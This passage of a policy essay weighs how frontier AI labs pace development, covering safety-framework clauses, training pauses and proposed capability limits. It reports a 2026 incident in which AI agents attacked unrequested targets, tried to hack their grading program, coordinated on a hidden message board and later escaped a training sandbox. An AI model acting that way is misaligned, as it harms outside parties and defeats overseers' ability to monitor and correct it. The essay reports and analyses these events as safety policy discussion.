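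A worse problem with the 80 and the 60 is that every lab can use them. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google. If two labs each believe they are the safer one, both will conclude that they have a duty to stay ahead, and at least one of them is wrong about being safer. Even a sincere belief can lead to the same behaviour as greed. The critics are right that the AGI framing makes haste look like a duty. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

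### When a rival goes first

Safety frameworks have contained a version of this reasoning. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in 2025 that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

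OpenAI's conditions were the strictest of the three because the company had to announce any weaker standard, which would make it hesitate to adopt one. Google DeepMind's wording gave outsiders the least to check. But all three companies could weaken their standards without anyone else's permission.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for misuse but not for loss of control. If a criminal can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal prevents very little. But if two labs each run a 5 percent risk that a model escapes and does serious damage, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent, assuming the risks are independent. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's precautions against escape less useful. A better clause would relax the safeguards against misuse but keep those against escape.

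### After the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most alarming case of lost control so far. In September, Amodei described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading it. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on Mowshowitz's blog, models in training at OpenAI had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and the company noticed only after the attack. OpenAI had by then been talking about the dangers of AGI for more than a decade. That talk had led it to create a framework and several teams, but not to do enough routine supervision to notice the message board before the attack.

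OpenAI's response interrupted its model development. By mid-August it had paused training for two weeks and announced new security rules, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying this second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

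OpenAI was probably right about what it stood to lose by pausing, since its main rivals were only months behind or ahead. But the pauses are weak evidence about the AGI framing, because any company whose product had broken into another firm's systems would have stopped to find out why, if only for legal reasons. The framing had more effect on what people concluded afterwards. Amodei argued that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who didn't expect such rapid progress could have treated the incident as a security flaw and done no more than fix it.

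Anthropic also slowed down for a time after the incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Otherwise each pause is voluntary, and the company can end it when it chooses.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic first wanted stronger security for the model's weights and better alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical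 staff to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that make its models more capable. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

Selling the next model six weeks late might cost Anthropic roughly $800 million. This estimate uses its third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week and assumes the model would raise that by 10 percent, which is a guess. The true figure may be lower because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover some of the time. That is a real cost, but a company that had just raised about $80 billion could bear it.

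In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. If having the next model would speed up research by 6 percent, getting it 42 days late means losing about two and a half days of research.

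Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated how long each measure would delay various milestones.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | None given |
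| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| Longer wait | 60 to 90 days: about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 60 days: 126 days for superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay is short because a lab can keep working with its best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. If the estimates are even roughly right, none of these measures would provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

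But the six weeks were mainly meant to give people time for safety work, not to postpone the danger. In that time, a hundred people can do more work than one person could in eleven years. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without it.

Pausing training in November would mean little if Anthropic had nothing to train then anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages regardless. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check. Until they report, the transfer of staff is the more convincing part of the announcement, because those people would otherwise be making Claude more capable.

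No accident forced the delay, so it is also better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that expecting very powerful AI can make a lab more careful. It answers at least some of the complaints from June, when Anthropic called for a way to slow AI down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he doubted the call was genuine. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, a company gives up nothing by publishing warnings, while its model launches and share filings show its real commitments. By that standard, Anthropic had made a modest commitment to safety by December.

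### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. They also suggested perplexity as a measure.

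Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of having no limits at all.

For now the proposal is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, since the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree. It still has some value. If a lab expects to fall behind by stopping alone, a conditional promise may be the most it can credibly offer, and arms-control treaties begin with such offers too. OpenAI would be giving something up if it named a first limit, let outsiders check it, and promised to stop there for a fixed period while the others decided. But a limit above anything it planned to train in the next year would still not restrict it.

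In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the labs similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

### Stopping altogether

Some people accept what the labs say about where AI is going and conclude that the labs should stop. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

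In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues against waiting for a deal. He compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. Even if six more generations of Claude remained before Anthropic lost control, he calculates, delaying each by 14 days would add only 84 days. He holds that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. This position is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against the essay *Against SURA*.

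Häggström's principle is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster. But stopping might make matters worse if a less careful lab took Anthropic's customers and staff and arrived when Anthropic would have. The dispute therefore depends on the 29 percent in the earlier example, and nobody has good evidence about how rivals would react, because no leading lab has ever stopped.

The case for a ban doesn't require certainty about extinction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines two well-known predictions that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. He traces both to the same chain, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. If each of these three steps had only a 50 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. That is far from almost certain, but it is still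 a much higher risk than any regulator would accept for an aircraft.

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for 2023, but by the same reasoning a pause would be much more useful now.

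People who want a ban need others to believe that AGI is coming, but the same belief attracts money to the labs. A reader of *AGI Hype* who thinks AGI is imminent complained that officials and funders accept that claim but treat everything after "therefore, we should stop" as empty words.

### Rules that don't mention AGI

Others would regulate particular harms without addressing the question of AGI. *AGI Hype* recommends policy on short-, medium- and long-term risks, based on research from the whole field rather than on Sam Altman's predictions. Karpf argues that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, so it can discourage harmful uses of AI whatever anyone calls the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

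Such rules could cover more of the labs' own worries than one might expect. A requirement to contain any agent that can hack, and to report any escape, would have applied to OpenAI in July without a judge having to decide whether the agent was AGI. The same reader of *AGI Hype* suggested that most present harms work the same way as those AGI would cause, only less intensely, so rules against present harms might also help with harms from AGI.

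These rules would have to cover models inside the labs as well as products on sale, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released. Legislators also have to know about a harm before they can write a rule against it. A decade ago, the people who worried about AI systems escaping human control were worried because they expected something like AGI, though no AI system had yet harmed anyone in that way.
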